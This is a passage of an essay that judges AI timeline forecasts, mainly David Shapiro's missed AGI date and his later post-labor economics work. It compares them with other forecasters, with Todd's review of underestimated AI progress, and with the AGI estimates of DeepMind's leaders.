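The new topic was "post-labor economics", Shapiro's theory of how people would get income and political power once machines did nearly all the work better and more cheaply. By 2026 he had written a treatise of about 180,000 words on it and founded a movement called Labor Zero. The index lists a newsletter on the theory from as early as 1 January 2024, so it would be unfair to treat the change simply as an escape from a failed prediction. But the change does make Shapiro's predictions harder to score, because the theory assumes that machines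 will beat people at all economically valuable work and doesn't depend on when this happens.

Shapiro sometimes became more cautious when his economic work involved numbers. In August 2025 he estimated that AI had absorbed 300,000 to 500,000 American jobs in seven months. In February 2026 he put the figure for the whole of 2025 at 200,000 to 300,000, counting jobs that employers never created. That is less than 0.2% of the country's roughly 160 million workers. His timeline for work had also lengthened. In an April 2025 newsletter, he estimated that AI would take about seven years to spread through the jobs done with a keyboard, screen and mouse. That runs to 2032, two years after the end of the window that Wang had thought too late.

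### How another forecaster handled a miss

*My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* revisits its writer's 2020 claim on Facebook that AGI was one to three years away. The post, written in August 2023 as that window was closing, restates the prediction, quotes the original reasoning and asks, "So where was I wrong?" It considers memory, made-up facts and the difficulty of keeping a language model on task, then concludes that the main error was timing. The writer had thought GPT-3 was most of the way to AGI, and had counted on big improvements in model design that never came. The writer still believed that predicting the next word is enough for AGI. A half-joking rule that you should multiply a software engineer's estimate by six turned one to three years into a new window of 2026-2038. A 12-year window is not very useful, and "right idea, wrong timing" is a comfortable conclusion to reach about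 yourself, but readers can see what the writer predicted, which assumptions failed and when to check again.

### Whether the forecast was early but right

Someone could defend Shapiro in the same way, as early but right about the direction, though he is not known to have done so himself. The nearest thing is the February 2025 title about predictions being too conservative, "even mine", but that is a different claim. A forecast of AGI by September 2024 could only have been too conservative if AGI had arrived sooner, so the phrase makes more sense as a comment on his slowdown videos.

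The defence is still worth considering, because recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but still predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of what AI scored. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

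Shapiro's date could also prove closer than Alex Irpan's even-odds date of 2045. If AGI arrives in 2028, Shapiro's date will have been about four years too early and Irpan's 17 years too late. Someone who planned around Shapiro's date would have been wrong, but perhaps less badly than someone who planned around Irpan's.

Todd's findings don't support Shapiro's date, however. They cover a period that began after his deadline, and they don't show that every aggressive forecast was sound. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Extending Shapiro's 18 months by the same factor of up to three, counting from March 2023, would move his deadline to September 2027 at the latest.

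The heads of Google DeepMind don't think AGI has arrived yet. "'It's Soon'" (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". In November, Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65% ("Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", Digg, November 2026). Both men run a laboratory that is trying to build AGI, so they have reasons to say it is close, but much less reason to deny that it has arrived if they believe it has.

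Shapiro deserves only modest credit for being right about the direction, because Legg shared much of his view in 2023. They differed on the date: Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and three years later he has barely had to change that estimate.
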